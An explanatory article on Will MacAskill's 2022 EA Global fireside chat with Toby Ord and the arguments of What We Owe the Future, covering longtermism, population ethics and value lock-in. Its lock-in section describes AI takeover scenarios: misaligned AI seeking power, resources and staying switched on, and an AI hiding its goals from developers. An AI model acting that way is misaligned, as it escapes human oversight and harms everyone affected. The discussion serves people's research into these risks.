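# Will MacAskill's 2022 EA Global fireside chat and What We Owe the Future

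## Which session was this, and what record of it exists?

At the end of July 2022, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord held a fireside chat, an informal interview in front of an audience. It was part of the opening session of EA Global, a conference in San Francisco for people involved in effective altruism. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out less than three weeks later, on 16 August.

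Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and acts on them. Its members apply this approach to their donations, careers and volunteering. The movement dates from about 2009, and much of its early work concerned global poverty. By 2022 several of its leading figures, including MacAskill and Ord, were also arguing for longtermism, the view that one of the most important moral tasks today is to look after the people who will live in the future.

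MacAskill was then an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford and a senior research fellow at its Global Priorities Institute. According to the biography in Podchaser's *Fireside chat* (2022), a podcast page for one of his earlier appearances, he also directed the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research and was co-founder and president of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had also helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *What We Owe the Future* followed *Doing Good Better* (2015), his introduction to effective altruism, and *Moral Uncertainty*, an academic book he wrote with Krister Bykvist and Ord.

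Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to the subject in a similar way. His early work on global health and poverty led him to create Giving What We Can. He then turned to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and wrote *The Precipice* about it. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that meeting Ord was one of the lucky events that helped start the movement.

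The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, the movement's main conference series. Local organisers run smaller conferences called EAGx. People apply to attend, and they go largely to meet one another. In its guide for San Francisco attendees, EA Global (2022) warned that newcomers tend to be surprised by how much of the event is networking, and advised them not to feel pressured to attend many sessions. This helps explain why the organisers film the talks, since attendees who spend the day in private meetings can watch them later.

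### The San Francisco session

EA Talks, a podcast made up mostly of EA Global videos repackaged as audio, carries the recording as "Opening Session + Fireside Chat" and lists MacAskill and Ord as the speakers. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast EA Talks*, a catalogue of the series, gives the release date as 21 October 2022 and the running time as 1 hour, 10 minutes and 6 seconds. According to the one-sentence description, Amy Labenz welcomes people to the conference, and MacAskill and Ord then have a discussion facilitated by Simran Dhaliwal. Labenz led the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Dhaliwal worked at Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises large donors. The conversation itself was somewhat shorter than the full running time, which includes Labenz's welcome.

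That catalogue contains mistakes. The entry for Haydn Belfield's talk on competition law and AI governance, from the same conference, has the description of Grigory Khimulya's talk about developing a COVID vaccine, which someone evidently copied from the episode released the day before. The opening session's entry has no such mismatch, since its title and description name the same two speakers. The closing session follows the same format, with remarks from Labenz and then the featured guests, Elie Hassenfeld and Olivia Larsen of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

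The conference ran from Friday 29 July to Sunday 31 July 2022 at the Palace of Fine Arts. EA Global expected around 1,500 people, which made it one of the largest events in the series. *Measuring good better* (2022), an event page from the Happier Lives Institute, which took part, lists the same dates and venue.

The time of the opening session is less certain. The venue was open from half past three until ten on the Friday, while the talks on Saturday and Sunday finished at about six. In June, Eli Nathan of the events team answered a question from Eevee (2022), in *What time does EAG San Francisco start and end?*, with a rough outline that had a drinks reception and careers fair on the Friday evening, perhaps preceded by a few small optional sessions. EA Global's earlier announcement also listed an opening reception on the Friday and full programmes on the next two days. Both outlines make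 Saturday morning slightly more likely than Friday evening, but Nathan stressed that the team had not yet fixed the timings, and a welcome on the first evening would have fitted the building's hours. Either way, MacAskill was on stage seventeen or eighteen days before his book went on sale.

### Recordings that resemble it

MacAskill spoke at EA Global often, and the podcast released its episodes long after the events, so a search for his "2022 fireside chat" can turn up the wrong conversation. The most likely mix-up is with a solo fireside chat he gave at EA Global London in 2021. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of EA Talks*, another copy of the catalogue, dates the audio release to 5 June 2022, at least five months after the event. Podchaser gives the same date, and the accompanying biography mentions his "upcoming book on longtermism". A reader who missed the year in the episode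 title could reasonably take the chat for an interview from the weeks before the book's publication.

The other London recording is of the opening talk that Labenz and MacAskill gave at the spring 2022 conference. *EA conferences in 2022* (Vaintrob and Wiley, 2021) gave provisional dates of 15 to 17 April for that conference.

| Session | Speakers | Length | Audio released | Subjects in the podcast listing |
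|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, July 2022: opening session and fireside chat | MacAskill and Ord, with Dhaliwal facilitating; welcome from Labenz | 1:10:06 | 21 October 2022 | None |
| London, 2021: fireside chat | MacAskill | 58:45 | 5 June 2022 | None, only a biography |
| London, April 2022: opening talk | Labenz and MacAskill | 34:39 | 28 June 2022 | Growth of the movement, ambition, responsibility, risks to its culture |

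According to the unusually detailed listing for the April talk, Labenz spoke about the value of one-to-one meetings and the growth of the community, and announced that EAGx conferences in Mexico and India had received grants. MacAskill began by reminiscing and giving advice on getting the most out of the conference. He then encouraged his listeners to be ambitious and to treat their opportunity to do good as an enormous responsibility. He also covered some risks to the culture of effective altruism and gave examples of projects that had gone very well.

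MacAskill (2022) gave some of the background to this in a forum post of 10 May, *EA and the current funding situation*. He set out his thinking about how much the movement's finances had changed and pointed readers to "my EAG talk", which he described as having a related theme with different emphases. He gave no date for that talk, but he almost certainly meant the one at EA Global London in April, since the subjects match and the San Francisco conference was still eleven weeks away.

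An older recording has even more in common with the 2022 session, because Ord and MacAskill also opened EA Global San Francisco in 2016. Their 2016 session was a keynote on the history and possible future of effective altruism, with Ord covering the past. Readers could mistake its published transcript for one of the 2022 conversation, because a search for the two names, the city and "transcript" leads to it.

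MacAskill also helped to open EAGxOxford, one of the smaller conferences. The podcast released that session on 23 November 2022, about a month after the San Francisco session, again with "Opening Session" in the title. It lasts under fifteen minutes, and Ord is not listed as a speaker.

### Audio, video and the missing transcript

For San Francisco, the organisers' policy was to film every session in the venue's two theatres and post the recordings on the EA Global YouTube channel, unless a speaker asked them not to. The podcast entry for the opening session includes audio and links to a video, so neither MacAskill nor Ord seems to have objected. In January 2023, Nathan and Darnell (2023) announced in *2022 EA conference talks are now live* that recordings from San Francisco and half a dozen other conferences were on the channel. They highlighted two San Francisco talks, one by Danny Hernandez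 on the trends driving AI progress and one with Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak and Heidi McAnnally-Linz on expanding anti-poverty and public health programmes. They did not highlight the opening session.

No transcript, captions or attendee's notes of the conversation have been found, so there is no known written source for the order of Dhaliwal's questions, the answers, or any disagreement between MacAskill and Ord.

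Press reports were unlikely to fill the gap because, under the ground rules in the EA Global guide, the few journalists who attended would not quote talks or informal conversations for publication. They could request interviews, and the guide referred anyone who wanted help preparing to Abie Rohrig at the Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill directed.

The title of the San Francisco session mentions neither *What We Owe the Future* nor longtermism. The two men may well have discussed the book, since MacAskill was about to publish it and the other speaker had already written one on existential risk. But the pair used their 2016 opening session to talk about the effective altruism movement itself, and MacAskill seems from the listing to have done the same in April 2022, only four months before his book on longtermism came out. That subject suits an opening session at least as well as an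 author interview does, because the audience has just arrived and is mostly committed to the movement already.

MacAskill's views from those months are much better documented in interviews, his own posts and the book, so any account of them has to draw on those sources. Of the interviews with a transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* is the closest in time. He recorded it with the economist Tyler Cowen on 7 July, three weeks before the conference. Cowen pressed him on the limits of expected value (weighing outcomes by their probability) and on which form of utilitarianism should govern the treatment of animals. Dwarkesh Patel, who had read the book before it came out, asked whether the accidents of moral history ought to make people suspicious of modern Western values. 80,000 Hours previewed the book in a long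 conversation that also covered MacAskill's mental health, his working habits and the rapid growth of philanthropic money around the movement.

*Q and A with Will MacAskill* records some of his thinking from when he was still writing the book. It is a lightly edited transcript of a session at the online conference EAGxVirtual, where he took questions and Habiba Islam moderated.

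## What case for longtermism was MacAskill making in 2022?

MacAskill wanted *What We Owe the Future* to make the case for longtermism that would have persuaded him ten years earlier. In 2009 he asked Ord what might be fundamentally mistaken about their plans for Giving What We Can, and Ord replied that perhaps they should be working on existential risk instead of global poverty. MacAskill told Rob Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that he had thought this "totally crackpot". He changed his mind over several years and decided in 2017 to focus on these questions.

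The argument MacAskill settled on is that future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive now can affect whether they exist and how well their lives go. He concluded that protecting their interests should be a key moral priority of our time.

### From the premises to a priority

To show that future people matter, MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops some glass on a trail. If someone will cut themselves on it, the hiker has as much reason to clear it up whether the injury is a week or a century away. The premise that future people matter depends on treating distance in time like distance in space, so that a harm doesn't matter less just because it comes later. The philosopher Michael Plant traces the example to Derek Parfit in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023).

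Some people who worry about catastrophes reject this. By MacAskill's account, the jurist Richard Posner, who wrote a book on catastrophic risk, discounted future welfare by about 2% a year. At that rate, a death 300 years from now counts about 1/400 as much as a death today. MacAskill's premise rules out that kind of discount, but still allows people to discount a benefit because it may never arrive.

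MacAskill bases his estimate of the number of future people on how long humanity might last. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. If it survives as long as a typical mammal species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilisation spread among the stars could last for hundreds of trillions. MacAskill gives each of these lifespans some probability, along with extinction in the near future. He says even the mammal estimate implies about 1,000 future people for every person alive today.

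That figure does not require much optimism. In his 2022 essay on the book, *The New Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya reaches it by supposing that humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its current population of 8 billion. If lives last about a century, that makes 8 trillion more people. At today's population, the same total would take only 100,000 years.

The claim that people can affect the distant future is harder to defend, and MacAskill narrows it a good deal because most effects fade. Faster economic growth makes technology plateau sooner, but he expects civilisation to reach that plateau within some thousands of years anyway. He also looked for inferior technologies that had become permanently entrenched, as the QWERTY keyboard is supposed to be, and found "approximately zero" plausible examples. A civilisation that lasts a million years has time to replace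 them. Preserving information or species may do a little good forever. For large and lasting effects, he relies on preventing extinction or permanent collapse and on improving the values that guide society.

Plant objects that the conclusion does not follow even if all the premises are true. Philosophers matter too, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but that hardly makes "philosopherism" a key moral priority. This is a fair criticism of the argument as MacAskill states it, but he supplied the missing step, which concerns neglect, in the interview with Wiblin. He guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the future, and said he would be very happy if the share reached 1%. Future people greatly outnumber present ones and receive almost none of the attention, which is not true of philosophers.

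This also explains why the book defends only the weak form of longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, had already defended the strong form, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. MacAskill gave Wiblin two reasons for defending the weaker view to a general audience. So little is spent on the long term that both views recommend spending more, so the difference has no practical effect yet. He was also very confident of the weak view, whereas the strong one was much more controversial and he was less happy to defend it in public. He did not know whether the best opportunities would run out at 1%, 10% or 50% of society's resources. Plant complains that readers never learn how seriously to take longtermism, and the book is indeed vague on that point.

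### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill introduces a way of comparing long-run effects in chapter 2. It has three parts:

- Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time.
- Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts.
- Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the action, because the state of affairs would not have held otherwise.

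The long-run value of the action is the product of significance, persistence and contingency. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder give a more formal version in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022), which they usually apply to expected value. They present it as a useful heuristic and accept that other methods will suit some decisions better.

One example in *What We Owe the Future* is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant armoured relatives of the armadillo that people hunted. The extinction is extraordinarily persistent, since the animals have been gone for 12,000 years and may stay gone until the end of the universe. But it may not have been very contingent, because a hunter who spared the last herd would probably have changed little if other hunters were on their way.

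Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, gives more everyday examples from Oslo. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures both last for one winter, but the vaccines have greater significance because they do more good. Stone sculptures have more persistence than snow ones, even though they might be less pretty. Jakob expresses contingency in reverse, as the share of time that would have happened anyway, so MacAskill's contingency of 0.2 becomes 80%.

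Suppose an action creates a state of affairs that is worth 5 units a year and lasts for 1,000 years. Without the action, it would have held for 800 of those years. The contingency is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2, and the value of the action is 5 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 1,000 units. The table compares this with two cases in which the state of affairs lasts for a million years.

| Illustrative case | Units a year | Years it lasts | Years it would have held anyway | Contingency | Value of the action |
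|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts a thousand years | 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Lasts a million years, same contingency | 5 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 0.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Lasts a million years, but the action only brings it forward by 200 years | 5 | 1,000,000 | 999,800 | 0.0002 | 1,000 |

If contingency stays the same, an action whose effect lasts a thousand times longer is worth a thousand times more. That is why MacAskill is so interested in value lock-in, the extreme case of persistence. But longer persistence adds value only if the action changes where history ends up. If the same thing would have happened 200 years later anyway, the action is worth the same 1,000 units however long the result lasts.

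### Survival and trajectory change

MacAskill describes two ways to improve the long-term future. People can make civilisation last longer by preventing extinction or permanent collapse, or they can make life better for as long as civilisation lasts (trajectory change).

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is mostly about survival. As a younger man, Ord sometimes took comfort in the idea that humanity's destruction might not be bad, since people who never exist cannot suffer. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, he changed his mind partly for utilitarian reasons and partly because of "ideal goods", things valuable in themselves and not only for the happiness they bring. The reviewer thought Ord had not fully explained why humanity's disappearance should matter to people already alive.

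MacAskill called his book a complement to Ord's. It has two chapters on moral change and value lock-in, followed by three on extinction, collapse and stagnation. Trajectory change is worth pursuing only if what people do now can affect which values a surviving civilisation settles on. MacAskill accepted that civilisation might settle on the same values regardless, but he gave this possibility much less weight than some other longtermists did.

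The two routes overlap because existential risk includes more than extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would destroy most of humanity's potential while leaving billions of people alive, so it is both an existential catastrophe and a change of trajectory. AI takeover also belongs to both routes. MacAskill told Wiblin that he counts AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, under trajectory change. Even if an AI system killed everyone, it would go on to build its own civilisation, which could be good or bad. Smaller improvements in values are the part of trajectory change outside existential risk, because they matter even when no catastrophe is at stake.

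He has since given trajectory change more formal support. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by how well things go if we do. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of what it could, removing all the risk would raise the expected value by a quarter, while doubling the 10% would double it. Those numbers are made up, but they show why MacAskill and Trammell could conclude that improving the future we get if we survive is of comparable priority to making survival more likely.

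### Can anyone predict effects that far away?

MacAskill told Wiblin that, nihilism aside, the argument against longtermism that troubled him most was about ignorance. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill and his fellow utilitarians were briefly longtermists who wanted to leave coal in the ground to provide energy for future generations. They badly underestimated the reserves, and the policy might have slowed the Industrial Revolution. People in a hundred years could see today's concern with AI and pandemics the same way. MacAskill also conceded that drawing attention to the power of AI might speed up its development.

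Plant can find no example in the book that clearly scores well on significance, persistence and contingency together. MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant doubts this, because campaigners for other rights seem to have had similar ideas around the same time. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, he says, that is a magnificent achievement but not evidence that anyone can change the world a million years from now. Such an achievement would belong in the table's bottom row.

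MacAskill has a good answer for extinction. Nobody needs to forecast the year 100,000 to know that an extinct species will still be extinct. For everything else he recommends actions that look good from many points of view. Clean energy is his favourite, and he counted six benefits:

- fewer deaths from air pollution, which he put at about three and a half million a year from fossil fuel particulates
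- less climate change
- faster technological progress
- cheaper energy for poor countries
- more coal left over for survivors who have to rebuild after a collapse
- less oil and gas money for authoritarian governments

Reducing the risk of war is another such action, as is building a community that can change its mind when new evidence comes in. Julian Baggini, reviewing the book for the Literary Review, concluded that MacAskill's programme does not require anyone to imagine distant millennia, since the best way to secure the long term is to pursue nearer goals.

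That makes the view safer but less distinctive. If longtermists mostly recommend things that are plainly good now, Plant asks, where is the "moral revolution" MacAskill promised?

### Does it matter whether more people exist?

Preventing extinction saves the people alive at the time and allows later generations to exist. MacAskill thinks most of its value comes from those later generations. Setiya thinks this view rests on a mistake. He defends the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a person with a good life does not in itself make the world better or worse.

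His test is to compare world peace, the death of 99% of humanity, and extinction. Many people think the biggest difference is between peace and the death of 99%. Longtermists think it is between the death of 99% and extinction, because humanity could recover from the first, while extinction would prevent trillions of births. If neutrality is right, those births don't count in the comparison, and small risks of extinction no longer outweigh everything else.

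MacAskill has several arguments against neutrality. One starts from a judgement nearly everyone shares, that it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer horribly for ten years and then die. He asks why a wonderful life should not count in favour of creating someone if a terrible life counts against it.

He also asks us to suppose that having a child who will suffer from migraines is neither better nor worse than having no child, and that the same is true of having a child without them. It seems to follow that the two lives are equally good additions to the world, which is absurd. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, called this a "truly, characteristically bad argument". Setiya replies that two options can be on a par without being equal, so being a poet may be on a par with being a philosopher even though a better-paid philosopher is better off than a badly paid one.

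That reply works, but it has an unwelcome consequence. Katie Steele's *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022) illustrates it with an example from Wlodek Rabinowicz. Two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4. If a third person is added at level 1, neutrality implies that the result is no worse. A world with all three people at level 3 is better than that result, since it is more equal and its total is 9 instead of 8, so it cannot be worse than the original world either. Yet one of the original people has dropped from 4 to 3, so the addition of a supposedly neutral person has cancelled out a real loss.

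Gains can disappear in the same way. Steele points out that neutrality plausibly implies that world peace is no better than extinction, although Setiya starts from the thought that most of us rank peace above extinction.

MacAskill's alternative also has drawbacks. It is close to the total view, which measures the value of a world by the sum of the wellbeing in it, though he adds a low threshold that a life must pass before it counts as an improvement. The total view implies what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that this implication is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant replies that many philosophers still find the total view unacceptable, so MacAskill should not have called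 his premises uncontroversial.

MacAskill told Wiblin that this dispute was "essentially irrelevant" to the basic case for longtermism, because people can also improve the lives of whoever is going to exist. That is mostly right, so Setiya's objection weakens the argument from survival far more than the argument from trajectory change. Plant sees a remaining difficulty, since any policy with large effects also changes who is born. If a policy leads to a happy Bob instead of a less happy Angela, it has not made life better for either of them. MacAskill can say that the world is better with Bob in it. Anyone who refuses to say so will struggle to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people who would otherwise never have been born.

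### Is longtermism an unnecessary detour?

Wiblin raised an objection from people who share MacAskill's worries. They argue that if the chance of extinction in the next century is 10% or more, everyone alive has enough reason to prevent it, and that talking about trillions of future people may distract them from the danger to themselves.

MacAskill agreed that reducing these risks would be extremely worthwhile even for someone who cared only about this century. But effective altruists look for the best thing to do, and he thought it would be suspicious if the same project were best for both the next hundred years and the next billion. His estimates were also lower than the objection assumes. He put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 3% and thought there were even odds that a takeover would involve killing people, which makes the combined chance about 1.5%. By comparison, he put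 his chance of dying of cancer at about 20%. Given those figures, he did not think extinction risk would be the top priority for someone who looked only at the next century.

He returned to the objection in writing around the launch. He said the argument from near-term risk was a good one, but people could make it while also promoting concern for future generations. He also warned against promoting a means without explaining the goal. Someone who hears that eating less meat is healthy may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Likewise, people who care only about surviving AI might align it and then let someone use it to entrench bad values. They might also prepare for pandemics that kill 90% of people, when preventing one that kills everybody could require quite different measures.

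How persuasive this is depends heavily on the 3% figure. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Plant thought that advanced AI had become "a very present concern". The higher the near-term risk, the less people need longtermism as a reason to work on survival. Longtermism adds more to the case for working on trajectory change, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born.

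## What is value lock-in, and how could AI cause it?

Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values governs the future for an extremely long time or indefinitely. MacAskill thinks AI could cause one, perhaps this century. His worry depends on moral contingency, which is how easily a society's values could have turned out differently. If every civilisation eventually reached the same values, it would hardly matter which ones AI preserved.

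### Could abolition have failed?

MacAskill calls something contingent if it could plausibly have gone another way, whether or not it happened by accident. His everyday example in the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours was the tune of "Happy Birthday", which he considers a dirge with an interval nobody can sing. Once it had become the standard, better tunes had no chance. Some moral values are not contingent. Looking after children tends to prevail as a value everywhere, because a society that didn't do it would do badly. Vegetarianism seems more contingent, since most of the world's vegetarians live in India because of religious tradition, and societies seem able to thrive on either diet.

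The abolition of slavery is a harder case, because nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong. The historian Anton Howes told MacAskill that abolition might have come decades or centuries later, or never, without the campaign that Quakers began in Pennsylvania and others took up in Britain. MacAskill thought this was a wild claim until he looked into it.

In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill collects evidence against the familiar alternative explanation, which goes back to Eric Williams in the 1940s, that industrialisation made slavery unprofitable. British colonies were producing 55% of the world's sugar just before Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. Emancipation was also expensive for Britain, so saving money is unlikely to have been the motive. In the four years after emancipation, British consumers paid 48% more for sugar than in the last four years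 of slavery, and taxpayers gave the planters £20 million in compensation.

A general drift towards liberal ideas may still have made abolition likely, as the historian David Eltis believes. MacAskill replies that societies tolerate moral inconsistency for a very long time. For example, people who are outraged by cruelty to dogs eat meat from factory farms. MacAskill's strongest support came from Christopher Leslie Brown, who had written that the British antislavery movement was "a historical accident". But when the two men spoke, Brown withdrew the word "accident" because abolition had many causes.

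In the notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill imagines rerunning history a hundred times, up to today's level of technology. He thinks at least 1% of the world's people would probably still be enslaved in between 10 and 90 of those histories. That range is wide, and he has only one real history to judge from. But even the low end would mean a serious chance that opposition to slavery, which almost everyone now shares, would not have prevailed.

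### The rival schools of ancient China

MacAskill's main historical example of lock-in begins in China in about the sixth or fifth century BC, when several schools of thought were competing for influence. Confucians taught self-improvement, respect for parents and obedience to rulers. Legalists thought people were selfish and favoured heavy punishments and a powerful army. Mohists wanted people to care about others as much as themselves, and some formed groups to defend weaker cities. Daoists distrusted rigid social rules.

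In 221 BC the state of Qin, whose rulers drew on Legalist ideas, finished conquering its rivals. It then tried to suppress other schools of thought by burning books and executing scholars. Rebellions broke out after the First Emperor died in 210 BC, and the dynasty fell within fifteen years of its victory.

A Happier World, a video series based on the book, presents Confucianism as the popular ideology that followed. The notes to What We Owe The Future describe a slower rise. The early Han court mixed Daoist beliefs with Legalist policies. According to one ancient history, it shut a Confucian in a pigpen to fight a boar because he had insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager. Emperor Wu, traditionally credited with making Confucianism the state doctrine, employed only six Confucian officials in half a century. Twelve reached leading positions in the 25 years of Emperor Xuan's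 reign, well over a century after the Qin fell. Confucianism then remained the philosophy of public life, with interruptions, until the last dynasty ended in 1912. The Communists suppressed it after 1949, but it is now reviving.

Neither attempt was permanent. The Qin depended on a living emperor and on subjects who tolerated him, and lost both within a few years. Confucianism lasted much longer because it did not rely on one ruler, but it still needed a state that trained officials in it and could keep rivals out. Foreign powers and new technology weakened that state in the nineteenth century, and revolutionaries then overthrew it.

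MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity one of the book's contentious claims. The evidence for it is patchy. People in countries with a Confucian heritage still give distinctive answers in international surveys, but MacAskill calls this suggestive rather than conclusive. He had also planned to use research on the lasting effects of slavery, but dropped it after critics attacked the methods and he commissioned a review of the key papers. History supports the idea that values can last for many centuries, but the claim that they could last for millions of years has to rest on something new.

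### What AGI could change

The new factor is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Lukas Finnveden wrote a report on lock-in for MacAskill's book and published the full argument with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They list four things that have brought down past governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. They think AGI could weaken all four.

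The argument begins with how to preserve values. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world through it, but nobody can ask them about a problem they never considered. Rulers with AGI could leave behind an AI system that had learned their values in detail and could apply them to new cases. Engineers can copy software exactly and correct random errors by comparing copies. If each copy of the data has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in different places protects against an earthquake or a meteor that would destroy every copy in one building.

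Copying an AI system exactly doesn't guarantee stable values, because a system that keeps learning may come to see its goals differently. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias the day the book came out. He wrote that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software, which is also immortal, "consistently rots".

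Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that this is a less certain part of their case. They suggest that a regime could store an untouched copy of its original AI system, run it for difficult decisions, and make newer systems follow its judgement. The regime could also reset systems that do routine work and take a majority vote among many copies with different experiences. As a last resort, it could ban the kinds of philosophy that might change its mind. This is a fairly good answer to Hanson, since no firm or nation has ever been able to consult its founders exactly as they were at the start. But if the original system had misunderstood its founders, these measures would preserve the misunderstanding.

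AGI could also free rulers from needing other people's consent. Every government so far has relied on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup. A regime that gave their jobs to loyal AI systems would no longer face that danger, and it could carry out enough surveillance to stop everyone else from organising. This may matter more than immortality. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If that is right, most dictators fall because they lose control, which obedient AI systems would help them keep.

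A regime would still face foreign enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. Permanent lock-in therefore requires a group or coalition that dominates the world, and AGI might produce one by speeding up economic growth. A country could expand its workforce as fast as it could build AI workers, and those workers could also do research. For example, if a country with a tenth of the world's output doubled its economy every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined within four years. Economists disagree about whether such growth is possible, because scarce inputs that AI cannot replace might hold it back.

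Hanson doubts this step most. He thinks MacAskill describes only one scenario that could lead to such a takeover, in which a single AI system very quickly outpaces everyone else. He finds that scenario implausible and can just as easily imagine a world of competing immortals. But *AGI and Lock-in* describes routes to lock-in that don't require such a sudden leap. The major powers could agree on a compromise and build AI systems to enforce it, or a dominant government could secure a few decades of stability and use them to arrange a few centuries more. Leaving aside alien civilisations, Finnveden and his colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are assessing feasibility and don't claim that anyone will choose to do it.

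### Whose values would last?

People who control aligned AI could use it to make their own values permanent. MacAskill asked Wiblin whether, if researchers had solved alignment, it would matter if AGI went to one of them, to Kim Jong-un or to Hitler. Some longtermists think that anyone advised by AGI would reflect and reach much the same conclusions. But if values are as contingent as MacAskill believes, it matters enormously who is in charge. Solving alignment would then make this kind of lock-in easier, because a dictator needs AI that follows instructions.

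Misaligned AI could lock in values that nobody chose. Power, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them whatever its developers intended. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the example of a program that is asked to solve a mathematics problem and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

A society of AI systems might also take control from humans but keep reasoning about morality and revising its views. In the notes to What We Owe the Future, MacAskill says he feels "clueless" about whether that would be better or worse than a world tied to human values.

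### Can people prevent lock-in without locking something in?

MacAskill wants to prevent lock-in by keeping options open. Ideally, humanity would reach what he calls the long reflection, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He thinks this would be worth many centuries. In the meantime, he recommends free speech, easier migration and political experiments, such as cities with their own laws.

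His example of an experiment is Shenzhen, which China made a special economic zone in 1979. Income per person there rose from $122 in 1980 to $29,498 in 2019, and the results encouraged reform elsewhere in the country. He adds in the book's notes that special economic zones have not, on average, grown faster than the countries around them, which is a reason to run many experiments and expect disappointing results from most of them.

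On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel raised a more awkward problem, which is that if today's better values are partly a matter of luck, people might lose them over a thousand years of reflection. MacAskill replied that moral change is not a random walk, because good arguments and empathy have some effect on what people believe. But he called this effect "a weak force, unfortunately", which is a significant concession because he wants good arguments and empathy to decide the future.

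MacAskill accepts that to stop any ideology from winning for good, people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free debate and limits on how far one country can dominate the others. He calls this the lock-in paradox. Ord has similarly suggested locking in a commitment to avoid extinction and trying, for now, to lock in little else.

That is coherent, since constitutions already protect some rights so that people can go on arguing about everything else. The practical difficulty is enforcement. Hanson pointed out that a central power strong enough to restrain competition between nations could itself fix the world's values, and complained that MacAskill had not considered the risk. *AGI and Lock-in* gives this worry some support. It suggests that it could be good to build institutions that only voting or moral reflection can change, but that building them might require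 some of the same methods a tyranny would use.

### MacAskill's view of AI in 2022

The book drew on a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for the timing of AGI. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with the brain and evolution, and when someone could afford it. Her best guess was a 50% chance by about 2050 and a 12–17% chance by 2036. More aggressive assumptions moved the 50% date to 2040, and more conservative ones to 2090.

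MacAskill was fairly optimistic when readers questioned him in August 2022. He doubted that AGI would come very soon or that an "ultra-fast takeoff" would follow, though he thought both were possible and that much of the risk came from those scenarios. He expected AI itself to help a lot with safety. He also expected a major response as AGI got closer, because he thought society was very cautious about new technology. He had not seen a convincing argument that alignment was extremely hard.

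His doubt about timing has aged worst, and within three years he had largely given it up.

MacAskill's hope that AI would help with safety is harder to judge, because developers would have to trust the systems doing the safety work. A system that hid its goals well enough to lock them in would be the hardest to catch.

### How he changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He told 80,000 Hours that he had once argued from long-run trends, reasoning that progress had been steady for a century and that it would be a remarkable coincidence to be alive at the most important time in history. Since then he had informally tracked whose predictions came true, and found that people who reasoned from the details of how things worked had done better on COVID, solar power and AI. Models were by then doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning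 research, and he thought AI able to automate its own development was in sight. He also argued that progress would be unusually fast over the next decade while AI investment grew from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, did not share his views.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, considers what would happen if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade. In the interview he applied this to the past. If events since 1925 had happened ten times faster, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day, but human decision-making would not have sped up to match.

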